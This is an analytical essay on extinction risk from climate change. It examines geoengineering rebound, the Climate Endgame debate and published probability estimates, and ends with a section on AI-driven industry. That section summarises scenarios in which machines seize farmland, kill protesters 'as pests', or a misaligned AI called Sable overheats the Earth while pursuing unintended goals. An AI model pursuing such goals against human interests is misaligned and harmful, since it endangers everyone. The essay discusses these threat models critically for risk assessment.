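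If the programme had been masking 3°C of warming, the fastest part of the rebound would be over in about 15 years, and the final climate would still leave large areas fit for farming. Extinction would require every community to fail during the transition, including those in places cool enough to tolerate the warming. But the links in this scenario are correlated, because one event kills most people and also sets off the warming that threatens the survivors.

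Baum and colleagues use the scenario to compare two risks. The first is that climate change without cooling might permanently destroy advanced civilisation by itself. Cooling reduces that risk but creates a second, that the rebound might prevent people from recovering from a separate disaster. In an invented example, the first risk is 1 in 10,000. A separate disaster has a 2% chance of happening while the programme is running, and the rebound would then have a 5% chance of preventing recovery. The second risk is therefore 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, so cooling would add far more risk than it removed. Both are risks of existential catastrophe, which people could survive.

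### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Kemp and colleagues want researchers to study chains like these systematically. In *Climate Endgame*, they blame the neglect of collapse and extinction partly on the targets of 1.5 and 2°C, which drew attention to lower levels of warming, and partly on a scientific culture that avoids drama. They expect most of the deaths in a climate catastrophe to come from what they call the "four horsemen": famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by insects and other animals.

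Kemp and colleagues propose a research agenda with four parts. The first is to study extreme climates over the long term, including beyond 2100. The second is to trace how warming could cause mass death and illness, and the third is to find out what makes societies fragile enough for one failure to set off others. The fourth is to combine the results with other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". They also ask the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its fourteen earlier special reports covered.

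Burgess and colleagues replied that science already pays too much attention to extreme scenarios. The two highest emissions scenarios, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, accounted for about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts, although many researchers considered them implausible. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke (2022) counted about 20 new studies a day that used them. Burgess and colleagues consider warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100 a more plausible high-end outcome. They cite economic projections in which that much warming costs roughly 2 to 15% of the world's output in 2100, while income per person still more than doubles in most countries.

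*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that counting scenarios doesn't measure research on catastrophe. Scenarios such as SSP5-8.5 specify emissions, so a study that uses one to project maize yields in 2100 adds to the count but may not examine export bans, riots or war. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022). He thought that Kemp and colleagues had overlooked many studies of high emissions, but agreed that those studies mostly covered direct effects and not how one crisis leads to another. Both sides' counts can be correct because they measure different things.

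The two sides also disagreed about how to combine risks. Kemp and colleagues list five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. They calculate that if each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one layer is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). Pielke calls this a simple mistake and multiplies the five 1% risks instead, which gives 1 in 10 billion.

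Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but their assumptions don't describe climate change well. The first assumes that failure in any one layer is enough, and the second that all five must fail independently. Very high emissions harm nobody unless the planet warms in response, so one failure is not always enough. But a catastrophe wouldn't need a one-in-a-hundred failure in every layer, since moderately bad outcomes in several could add up, and trouble in one layer makes trouble in the next more likely. Pielke's version fits extinction better than it fits a global catastrophe, because extinction requires a long series of failures.

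Some of this dispute is about evidence. Later work on emissions has favoured Burgess and colleagues, since modellers have dropped the highest scenarios. Kemp and colleagues had already accepted that such emissions looked unlikely, but argued that stronger feedbacks or longer-lasting emissions could produce the same temperatures. They also argued that less warming could cause a catastrophe in a fragile society. Baum (2024) agrees that moderate warming would probably need a complex chain of events to do that, but adds that uncertainty about such chains is a reason to take them seriously. If the best guess is that warming will kill 1% of the world's population, being less sure of that guess usually means giving a higher probability to a death toll above 10%.

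Other disagreements are about priorities, and better evidence on emissions wouldn't settle them. Two people could agree that collapse has a 1 in 1,000 chance and still disagree about funding, because one thinks the stakes justify the effort and the other thinks it would displace work on more likely futures. Burgess and colleagues also fear that apocalyptic predictions encourage rash or brutal policies, citing China's one-child policy, which followed alarm about overpopulation. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, support the research but worry that it could make people feel hopeless. How people respond to such warnings can be tested, but Kemp and colleagues report that studies comparing fearful and hopeful messages have had mixed results.

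Research since 2022 has made some progress on the agenda's third part, the fragility of societies. Studies of civil conflict now cover more places, find smaller average effects and show more clearly how income changes the risk. The African model by Ferguson and colleagues comes closest to representing a cascade, with conflict and poverty worsening each other, but the outcome it estimates is decades of economic decline on one continent.

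## Published probabilities and how they were reached

Few researchers have estimated the probability that climate change will lead to extinction or existential catastrophe, and their estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand. Most were comparing threats to humanity's long-term future, often to help people decide which one to work on.

Aird (2020) collected the earlier estimates in a public database, including figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), a 2015 report on twelve global risks by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and a 2016 article by Roman Duda for 80,000 Hours. Halstead published his estimates in 2022, as did Benjamin Hilton in a new profile for 80,000 Hours. The organisation has since lowered Hilton's figures, and the current ones appear in 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*. The US Congress required an official assessment of global catastrophic risks, which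 RAND produced as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

| Source | Outcome | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in Aird | Extinction, or collapse without recovery | 100 years | Not recorded by Aird | 1 in 10,000 |
| Duda (2016), in Aird | Share of humanity's future potential lost through warming above 5°C | 100 years | A range of 0.5–10% multiplied by about 20% | 0.1–2% |
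| Ord (2020), book, in Aird | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | Judgement | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord (2020), interview, in Aird | Drop in total existential risk if climate change were not a problem | To 2120 | Rough guess | 0.1–1 percentage points |
| Hilton (2022), direct | Extinction | Not stated | Guess | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Hilton (2022), indirect | Contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | Guess, scaled up from the direct figure | About 1 in 1,000 |
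| Halstead (2022), direct | Extinction | All time | Several models | Struggles to exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead (2022), indirect | Existential catastrophe | Not stated | Model of war between major powers | About 1 in 100,000; struggles to exceed 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours (current), direct | Extinction | Not stated | Guess | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours (current), indirect | Contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | Guess, scaled up from the direct figure | About 1 in 10,000 |
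| Willis and colleagues (2024) | Extinction | – | – | None given |

Some of the spread comes from differences in what people were estimating. Ord's 1 in 1,000 includes the risk of a collapse with no recovery, which Halstead's direct figure leaves out because it covers only extinction. That alone would make Ord's figure higher, but Halstead's covers all time rather than just the next hundred years, which would raise his relative to Ord's.

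Even the estimated chance of a given amount of warming depends on the forecaster's assumptions. Halstead, assuming current policy, puts the chance of passing 4°C this century at about 5%. Willis and colleagues, who also count the commitments governments have made under the Paris Agreement, put it at under 1%.

### What Ord judged

Ord reached his 1 in 1,000 by judgement rather than from a formula. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the book as giving Ord's own assessment of how likely the various risks are. Ord, as quoted by Aird, asks readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective, because he means them only to show the right order of magnitude. On that reading, 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000.

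Physical evidence helps with such a judgement mainly by ruling things out. Ord found it hard to see how heat stress alone could cause an existential catastrophe, even at 20°C of warming. His figure therefore presumably reflects mostly unidentified mechanisms, or known harms combining in unexpected ways. No data could show whether the right probability for these is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Estimates of extinction risk from asteroids start from a measured frequency. Scientists use craters and telescope surveys to estimate that an object about 3 kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once every 10 million years, or 1 in 100,000 per century, according to Willis and colleagues. Whether such an impact would kill everyone is still a matter of judgement. Climate change has no equivalent frequency, because there is no record of other industrial civilisations burning their coal.

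In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord also guessed that total existential risk would fall by between 0.1% and 1% if climate change were not an issue for the next century. Aird takes this to mean percentage points, because Ord called climate change a bit bigger as a risk factor than as a risk in its own right. On that reading, the upper end is a thousand times Halstead's best guess for indirect risk.

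However, Ord was answering a broader question than Halstead. He imagined that, without climate change, the people now working on it would turn to other dangers and countries would have more goodwill for dealing with other problems. Part of his figure therefore reflects effort that climate change diverts from those problems, which a model of climate-driven war would leave out.

### What Halstead calculated

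Halstead built several models of direct extinction risk. A simple model of this kind multiplies three probabilities: that people burn all the recoverable fossil fuel, that the planet then warms by more than some extreme amount, and that this warming kills everyone.

Halstead estimates a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C of warming if all fossil fuels are burned. He gives reasons to think burning them all is unlikely, since it would take major advances in coal mining and a dramatic slowdown in low-carbon technology. To illustrate with invented figures, if the chance of burning them all were 1 in 100 and the chance that such warming would kill everyone were 1 in 200, the total risk would be 1/100 × 1/6 × 1/200, or 1 in 120,000. If the chance that such warming would kill everyone were instead 1 in 20, the total would be 1 in 12,000.

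The 1 in 6 comes from climate science, and energy economics can inform the first number. The last number, the chance that extreme warming would kill everyone, is a judgement about a world that nobody has observed. Someone who thought that chance was ten times higher would get an answer ten times higher from the same climate data. Halstead's statement that he struggles to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 therefore reflects which inputs he finds believable.

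Halstead's indirect estimate depends even more on judgement. In the route he considers most plausible, warming damages farming, which leads to civil conflict and then to war between states. Some evidence supports the last step, since countries with civil conflicts are more likely to get into military disputes with others. The greatest danger would be a war between major powers. He finds it hard to see climate change as an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China. He thinks it could matter more between India and Pakistan or India and China, though other causes still seem much more important there.

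A second invented example shows how sensitive the estimate is to its inputs. Suppose climate change adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a war between major powers, and 1 in 200 such wars ends in existential catastrophe. The indirect risk is then 0.002 × 0.005, or 1 in 100,000, the same as Halstead's best guess. If climate change added 2 points instead, and 1 in 20 such wars ended in catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, the same as his upper figure. Each input is ten times larger in the second case, and research on interstate war is far too limited to show which case is closer to the truth.

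Halstead warns that such models can give false precision and anchor readers even when the models are bad, and that many of the considerations have essentially no literature behind them. He publishes the numbers anyway because they show people exactly where they disagree. That makes the model worth reading, but it doesn't justify quoting its output without his warnings.

### How 80,000 Hours reached 1 in 1,000,000

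80,000 Hours starts from a worst case in which people burn all the recoverable fossil fuel, the cloud decks over the oceans break up, and Earth warms by about 13°C. It concludes that enough land would stay habitable and farmable for people to survive.

It also considers whether the loss of other species could cause farming to collapse. Pessimistic models project that by mid-century, up to 40% of species will be bound for eventual extinction. But estimates cited by 80,000 Hours suggest that losing all animal pollinators would cut farm output by only about 10%. This weakens the case for a farming collapse, but pollinators are only one part of an ecosystem, so it doesn't show how likely a collapse is.

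After this survey, 80,000 Hours guesses, without showing a calculation, that the chance of warming severe enough to cause extinction directly is less than 1 in 1,000,000. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (October 2024) notes that this is comparable to Ord's estimate for asteroids. The asteroid estimate, however, rests partly on a measured frequency.

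The guess has also changed since it was first published. In 2022 Hilton suggested a direct risk of about 1 in 10,000, and an indirect contribution at most ten times higher. 80,000 Hours has since cut the direct figure by a factor of at least 100 and the indirect one by a factor of ten. The outlook for warming changed much less, with central projections of 2.7°C from both Halstead in 2022 and 80,000 Hours in 2024. A hundredfold revision suggests that the original figure was not reliable to within a factor of ten, even if a better argument justified the change.

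Calculating the indirect risk by scaling up the direct risk is also hard to justify. Heat that could never kill everyone directly might still help start a nuclear war, so a lower estimate of the direct risk gives little reason to lower the estimate of the indirect risk.

### What a model leaves out

80,000 Hours cites a projection by R. Daniel Bressler of 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and nearly 300 million in the model's most extreme scenario. Even the higher figure is under 4% of the people now alive. But Bressler counted only heat-related deaths, not those from floods, crop failures, civil unrest or wars over water, so his projection doesn't put an upper limit on deaths from climate change.

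Unknown feedbacks cause a similar problem for estimates of direct risk. Suppose an argument implies a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction, and a reader is 99% sure the argument is sound but would put the risk at 1% if it were wrong. Her overall estimate should then be about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To keep her estimate to about 2 in 1,000,000, she would have to be something like 99.9% sure of the argument and put the risk at only 1 in 1,000 if it were wrong.

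80,000 Hours replies that unknowns should mostly cancel out, drawing on the IPCC's judgement that the different lines of evidence on climate sensitivity are unlikely to be biased in the same direction. This argument supports the best estimate well but is weaker for the extremes, because errors that cancel on average can still widen the range of possible values. If climate sensitivity follows a bell curve centred on 3°C with a standard deviation of 0.7°C, the chance of a value above 6°C is about 1 in 110,000. If unknowns widen the standard deviation to 1°C without moving the centre, the chance becomes about 150 times higher, or 1 in 740.

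### Weitzman's fat tail

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the shape of the curve matters as well as its width. Scientists have limited data on climate sensitivity, so they are unsure both of its value and of how wrong their estimates might be. Allowing for the second uncertainty gives the curve a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than in a bell curve.

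The table compares two invented curves for eventual warming. Both give a 5% chance of more than 5°C, so ordinary data might not distinguish between them. In the fat-tailed curve, the probability falls to one eighth each time warming doubles. Harm, in arbitrary units, grows tenfold with each doubling.

| Warming above | Bell curve | Fat tail | Harm | Fat-tail probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
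| 5°C | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.050 |
| 10°C | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 160 | 10 | 0.063 |
| 20°C | Practically zero | 1 in 1,280 | 100 | 0.078 |

A planner using the bell curve can safely ignore everything above 10°C. With the fat tail, each doubling adds more expected harm than the one before, so the total keeps growing until the modeller imposes a limit. Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit calculation can depend mainly on how the economist treats the extremes, about which there is the least evidence.

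His argument shows that anyone who assumes a thin tail has largely assumed that the expected harm from extreme outcomes is small. The argument concerns expected harm, so it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

When Weitzman wrote, the IPCC would not exclude climate sensitivities well above 4.5°C. The 90% range in the 2020 assessment by Sherwood, Webb and colleagues ends at 4.7°C, or at 5.7°C under less favourable assumptions, though they advise caution about ranges stated with such high confidence. This makes a sensitivity of 6°C much less plausible, but knowing roughly where the top 5% of the probability distribution begins provides only weak evidence about its top millionth.

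The geological record is more useful for the far extremes, because the planet has been over 17°C warmer without a runaway. The probability it can support depends on which cases are counted. The 145 million years since the start of the Cretaceous contain 1.45 million centuries, and the absence of a runaway in all of them would suggest a chance below about 1 in 500,000 per century. There are far fewer cases if only sudden releases of carbon count. If there had been ten, each with a 25% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 6% chance that none ended in disaster. The record can't support odds of 1 in 100,000 without physical theory.

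The finite supply of fuel also limits how much warming people can cause, whereas a fat-tailed curve has no upper end. Together, these constraints answer Weitzman's argument fairly well for direct extinction through heat. They are much less useful for indirect risk, because rocks and ice cores hold no evidence of how governments and armies, including those of nuclear powers, would behave on a hotter planet.

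80,000 Hours also replies that every large risk could be worse than the models suggest. Scientists have put far more work into modelling the climate than anyone has put into modelling an AI catastrophe, so climate change may be less likely to turn out much worse than expected. This is a reasonable argument for ranking climate change below other risks, but it doesn't support the figure of 1 in 1,000,000, since all the risks could be higher than their published figures.

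### Shared sources and missing answers

Agreement between several estimates is less reassuring when people didn't reach them separately. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures and talked at length. 80,000 Hours thanks Halstead for comments on its profile, recommends his report and Ord's book, and uses one of Halstead's adjusted figures for recoverable fuel. All three belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They may all be right, but they share many assumptions, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

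Repeating an estimate can make the evidence look even broader. The *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* quotes his indirect estimate, then accuses many Democrats of "outrageous hyperbole" based on odds "well below one in a thousand". It adds no new estimate, and it presents as settled fact a best guess that Halstead gave with caveats.

Most climate scientists have not published a probability of extinction. 80,000 Hours writes that most scientists think direct extinction is close to impossible, but cites no survey. Willis and colleagues note that the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming does not identify climate change as an existential risk to humanity. That is weak evidence of low risk, because a report that never examined extinction would not identify it either. Aird lists median forecasts from a 2008 conference survey for extinction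 through AI, pandemics, nanotechnology and nuclear war, but none for climate change. The missing forecast is not evidence of what the participants thought of climate risk.

RAND deliberately gives no probability. Willis and colleagues explain that the evidence is too sparse for many of the risks they studied, and that asking experts for estimates would probably not help with very new or poorly understood ones. They also worried that a single scale would hide the differences between risks such as an asteroid and a warming climate. Instead, they describe each risk's causes and consequences, concentrating on direct effects. They say that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability, so the missing figure should not be treated as zero.

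Baum argues that some earlier work has understated the case for treating climate change as a global catastrophic risk, which is compatible with a very low chance of extinction. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic than most, and guesses that even in the worst 1% of scenarios climate change is extremely unlikely to kill more than a billion people. That guess depends heavily on wars not happening, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that some people would survive the heat.

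### The ranking and the exact figures

The evidence doesn't support any of the exact figures. It can't distinguish a direct risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000,000, and the indirect estimates are even less certain. The broader judgement that direct extinction is very unlikely is much better supported, because it is based on the fuel supply, past climates and the survival of cool places to live, and doesn't depend on any number in the table.

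The ranking of climate change below AI and engineered pandemics is somewhat more reliable than the figures themselves. Ord puts existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, which are about 100 and 30 times his figure for climate change. Only a very large error that affected climate change much more than the other risks would reverse that order. Halstead and 80,000 Hours also rank climate change below both. But the figures for AI and pandemics are judgements too, and critics have disputed them. In Aird's database, James Fodor puts the risk from one AI pathway at 0.05%, half of Ord's figure for climate change.

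Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates give a different order, with climate change above nuclear war. Aird records them as 0.01% for climate change, 0.005% for nuclear war, and 0.0001% each for pandemics and synthetic biology. Their estimate for AI runs from 0 to 10%, which is too wide a range to rank.

Some published rankings also depend on more than probability. 80,000 Hours moved climate change down its list of problems in 2024 partly because annual spending on it had nearly doubled, to $1.265 trillion, which leaves less for one more person to achieve. The lower ranking was not a new estimate of extinction risk.

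Sources disagree most about how climate change compares with nuclear war. Ord gives both risks the same 1 in 1,000, while 80,000 Hours thinks climate change is more than ten times less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, even with indirect effects included. The two risks also overlap, so their order might depend on whether the forecaster counts a nuclear war that drought helped to start under climate change or under nuclear war.

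## What AI-driven industry could do to the planet

The low estimates of extinction risk from climate change assume an industry run by people. It burns a limited stock of fuel, and its owners and workers need food and bearable weather. Some writers on AI describe an industry without these limits, because machines would run it, get power from other sources and not need farms. In their scenarios, it kills people mainly by taking the land that feeds them or by heating the planet.

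### Solar panels on farmland

Critch and Tsimerman's story of lost farmland begins in 2026, with language models handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries later grant them legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and quickly overtake people at almost every remaining paid task. They become the world's main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of voters. Then, in one region after another, it becomes more profitable to cover fields with solar panels or other equipment for machines than to grow food on them. Pollution that poisons people but is harmless to machines also rises in some places. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects.

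Nobody in this story decides to starve humanity. Land goes to whoever can pay most for it, and people without wages can't outbid machines.

Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as a possibility to avoid, so its early dates matter less than its logic. People would have to lose their political power as well as their income, because a government that answered to human voters could reserve land for farming. Many would also have to lose their property, because a family that grows its own food on its own land doesn't need wages. Such a family would starve only if debt, taxes or force took the land, or if pollution ruined the crop, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain how this would happen to every such family. The story does include some force, since the machines kill violent protesters "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman classify the whole story as unintentional because nobody aims to wipe out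 humanity, but some of the killing is deliberate and helps keep people from controlling the land.

Their term "omnicide" is also broader than extinction, because it covers events that kill "almost all" humans. A famine that killed 99.99% of the people now alive would leave about 800,000. To kill the survivors too, the machines would have to occupy or poison nearly every place where a few thousand people could farm or fish.

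A rough calculation shows how large such an industry would have to be. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts. Sunlight at ground level averages roughly 180 W/m² over day and night, so a solar panel that converts a fifth of it supplies 36 W/m². Panels on all 1.6 billion hectares of cropland would supply about 28 times today's energy use, and panels on all the world's land would supply about 260 times today's use.

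AI-driven industry would have little reason to start with cropland, because deserts are sunnier and cheaper. Deserts cover roughly a fifth of the land, enough to supply about 50 times today's energy use. Industry would take some farmland earlier because it is close to cities and power lines. But there would be a general shortage of land for food only if industry grew to dozens of times its current size or put its equipment in places that made little economic sense.

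### Factories that heat the Earth

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tell a story in which AI-driven industry overheats the Earth. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's review of the book, an AI called Sable develops tiny molecular machines and fusion reactors but never launches a coordinated attack. Fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories. The oceans, used as coolant, boil away, and the AI eventually turns all of the planet's matter into factories, solar panels and computers.

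According to a review by Astral Codex Ten, the book presents this as one example of how a disaster might unfold, with the caveat that nobody can know the details. The underlying claim is that a very capable AI would have goals nobody intended and would pursue them with whatever resources it could get. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says "we tend to die as a side effect" if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

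In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI will, with high probability, kill everyone if the world stays on its current course. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99% and gives a personal estimate below 25%. These figures cover every way AI might kill everyone. Physicists can calculate how much energy it would take to overheat the Earth, but not whether anyone will build an AI like Sable.

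An AI like this might also kill people on purpose. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The first would then have a motive to get rid of people even if it didn't need their land. The heat might still be what kills them, but the AI would intend their deaths.

### Heat, gases and land

Some of this damage comes from changes to the climate. The energy that industry uses ends up as waste heat, which warms the planet. If the power plants shut down, this extra heat would escape to space and the surface would begin to cool. But greenhouse gases build up from year to year, and much of their warming persists long after the factories close.

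People can lose access to farmland and starve without any change in the climate, and poisonous pollution can kill them without warming the planet. Evidence that people could survive 10°C of warming therefore does not rule out Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

AI-driven industry might mostly emit greenhouse gases as people already do, but faster. At today's rate of about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, 3 trillion tonnes of fossil carbon would last 300 years. If the rate grew by 30% a year, the same fuel would be gone in about 17 years. That would leave farmers and governments almost no time to adjust, but the eventual warming would be the same because the total amount of fuel burned would be the same.

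Data centres currently affect the climate mainly through their emissions. The Nation (2025) reports that electricity for American data centres is about 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average, because much of it comes from gas. Three gas plants that will power a Meta data centre in Louisiana are meant to run for 30 years.

Suppose data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, all from gas plants that emitted half a kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. They would have emitted about 0.24 billion tonnes of CO2, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.0001°C. Thirty years at that rate would add about 0.003°C. The heat from the same electricity, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to about 0.0001 W/m². Even with strong feedbacks, that heat would warm the planet by less than 0.0001°C, and the warming would grow from year to year only if electricity use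 did. Counting the heat lost at the power stations might double or triple the warming from heat. At present, data centres' emissions matter much more than their heat, and neither is nearly large enough to threaten the planet's habitability.

### How much energy would it take?

If industry grew enormously on clean power, its waste heat could matter more than its emissions. In 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko wrote that, if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat people produced would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) revisits the problem for any planet with a technological species.

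The world used 180,000 TWh of energy in 2022. Spread over Earth's whole surface and the whole year, that energy averages about 0.04 W/m². The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 W/m², nearly 70 times as much.

In their calculation, the Earth absorbs about 238 W/m² of sunlight and its surface averages about 288 K. Since radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, waste heat of Q watts per square metre warms the surface by:

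288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1] degrees

Warming the surface by 10°C, from 288 K to 298 K, would increase the heat it radiates by about 14.6%, since (298/288)⁴ is about 1.146. Waste heat would have to supply that increase of about 35 W/m², which is some 870 times today's waste heat. Energy use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, so an 870-fold rise would take roughly two more thirtyfold increases, one after the other.

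The table applies the formula to several levels of warming. Balbi and Lingam use 6°C as a threshold because, in one set of models, a rapid rise of that size could cause a worldwide collapse in biodiversity. They use 42°C because it would bring the average temperature to 330 K, which is typical of a moist greenhouse. The second row for 10°C assumes that feedbacks amplify waste heat as strongly as they amplify the warming from CO2.

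| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 20 | 510 | 630 | 24 | 9 |
| 10°C | 35 | 870 | 680 | 26 | 10 |
| 10°C, with feedbacks | 13 | 325 | 580 | 22 | 8 |
| 42°C | 172 | 4,300 | 840 | 32 | 12 |

Warming of 10°C would leave some cool places habitable, but at 42°C of warming nowhere would be habitable without artificial cooling. Going from 10°C to 42°C would take about 160 years with growth of 1% a year, six years with growth of 30%, and two years with annual doubling.

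The formula gives the temperature at which the planet eventually settles. The ocean would slow the warming, but not for long. If little of the heat mixed deeper, a steady 35 W/m² would at first warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by 3 or 4°C a year.

### Feedbacks make the threshold lower

Balbi and Lingam's formula holds the atmosphere fixed, so it leaves out feedbacks. They say it therefore probably underestimates the temperature. They checked it against climate simulations of the industrial regions of the United States and western Europe in 2100. With 1.2 W/m² of waste heat, their formula gives 0.36°C of warming there, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

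The gap could be larger for the whole planet. The formula gives about 0.3°C of warming per W/m², while the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity gives about 0.77°C. Using the IPCC estimate, ten degrees of warming would take about 13 W/m² instead of 35. This adjustment is crude because feedbacks may change in a much hotter climate, but at 30% growth it brings the date forward by only four years.

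The radiation limit behind the runaway greenhouse is a more serious problem, because waste heat directly reduces the margin below it. Goldblatt and colleagues found a margin of 24 W/m² for the preindustrial climate, which waste heat would eliminate at about 600 times today's energy use. If their model treats clouds and dry air correctly, the 35 W/m² that the simple formula equates with 10°C of warming might therefore leave the planet with no temperate climate.

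### Solar power would run out of land first

Most sunlight that lands on a solar panel would have warmed the planet anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected back to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of energy they absorb, compared with about one unit for each unit of energy from fuel or nuclear reactors.

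That ratio assumes panels that convert all the light they absorb into useful power. Real panels convert only about a fifth, so they add more heat for each unit of electricity. But fuel and nuclear plants also waste much of their energy, and solar power usually still adds less heat for the same output. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power need not add heat directly, though Balbi and Lingam doubt whether they could support exponential growth.

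Perfectly black panels covering the entire planet would add about 102 W/m², or about 27°C of warming by the simple formula. To cause 10°C of warming, they would have to cover a third of the Earth's surface, which is more than all the land. If feedbacks were as strong as those for CO2, they would have to cover a little under half the land. These figures probably overstate the warming, because the calculation assumes that panels would absorb light that clouds now reflect before it reaches the ground. Panels floating on the sea would add little heat because water is already dark.

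A solar-powered industry would therefore threaten people's food supply before it made the whole planet too hot. Fusion or another compact source could overheat the Earth while leaving most farmland uncovered. The dangers in the two stories about AI-driven industry differ partly because the power sources differ.

### Would industry move into space?

Factories in space could radiate their heat without warming the Earth. Balbi and Lingam treat this as one of three possible futures for a technological species with growing energy use. The other two are extinction and a slowdown in growth. Moving only the power stations would not be enough, because if satellites collected sunlight and beamed the energy down, machines on the ground would still turn it into heat.

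Space also offers far more room. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an industry that could spread through the solar system would lose very little in the long run by leaving the Earth alone. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. The early stages would be more dangerous, because industry would have to build its first rockets and space factories on Earth. Keeping the Earth livable might delay it by months or years. A single patient AI might accept the delay, but one with rivals could fall behind them.

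Industry could also block some sunlight to offset its own heat. Offsetting 35 W/m² would require cutting the sunlight the Earth absorbs by about 15%. That would leave less light for crops and solar panels, and if the shading failed, temperatures would rebound, much as they would if stratospheric spraying stopped.

### How fast could industry grow?

The dates in the table depend much more on the growth rate than on the exact amount of heat. Cutting the waste heat from each unit of energy to a tenth would delay them by about 230 years at 1% growth, but by only nine years at 30% growth and a little over three if energy use doubled annually.

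Balbi and Lingam consider growth in energy use of 1 to 3% a year, close to their average of about 2% for the industrial era. At 2%, the formula gives 10°C of warming in about 340 years. They also cite a study of ten possible futures for human technology a thousand years from now. Five have no growth in energy use. In another, artificial intelligences expand into space, but energy use still grows only 1% a year.

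Growth of 30% a year or more is therefore well outside the range that researchers on waste heat usually study. Economists who study automation have discussed it as a possible result of AI replacing most human labour. The supply of workers now limits how much industry can build. If robots could do all the mining, manufacturing and building of more robots, the workforce could grow as fast as the factories. However, these economists usually mean growth in output. Energy use might grow more slowly if software made up an increasing share of output or if machines became more efficient.

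Solar panels give a rough idea of how fast physics would allow industry to grow. A modern panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it, or somewhat longer in cloudy places. An industry that put all its power into making more panels could therefore, in theory, double in about a year. But it would also need mines, factories, power lines and robots, which all take energy and time to build. Annual doubling is therefore closer to a best case for today's technology than a forecast, although new technology might allow faster growth.

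Waste heat also reaches a dangerous level only if growth is sustained. If energy use doubles every year, it quadruples in two years and waste heat rises to about 0.16 W/m², which is still small compared with the effect of greenhouse gases. Waste heat reaches about 5 W/m² after seven doublings and about 41 W/m² after ten. An industry that grew explosively for five years and then ran short of copper or cooling water would not come close to a dangerous level. But if growth did continue, people who watched only the average temperature would see little sign of trouble until a few years before the planet became uninhabitable.

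Warming could also shut down human industry without stopping machines. Balbi and Lingam point out that growth could cause a civilisation to collapse without killing everyone, which would cut its energy use and let the planet recover. Human industry could collapse this way because it depends on workers and customers who can't tolerate the heat. Machines would be affected much less. A power plant that runs on steam at 600 K can convert at most 50% of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 300 K, and at most about 47% when they are at 320 K. Twenty degrees of warming, enough to make most of the world unlivable, would reduce the plant's maximum output by only a few per cent. Machines would therefore have little practical reason to stop unless they, or whoever controlled them, cared about people.

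### RAND's study of deliberate extinction

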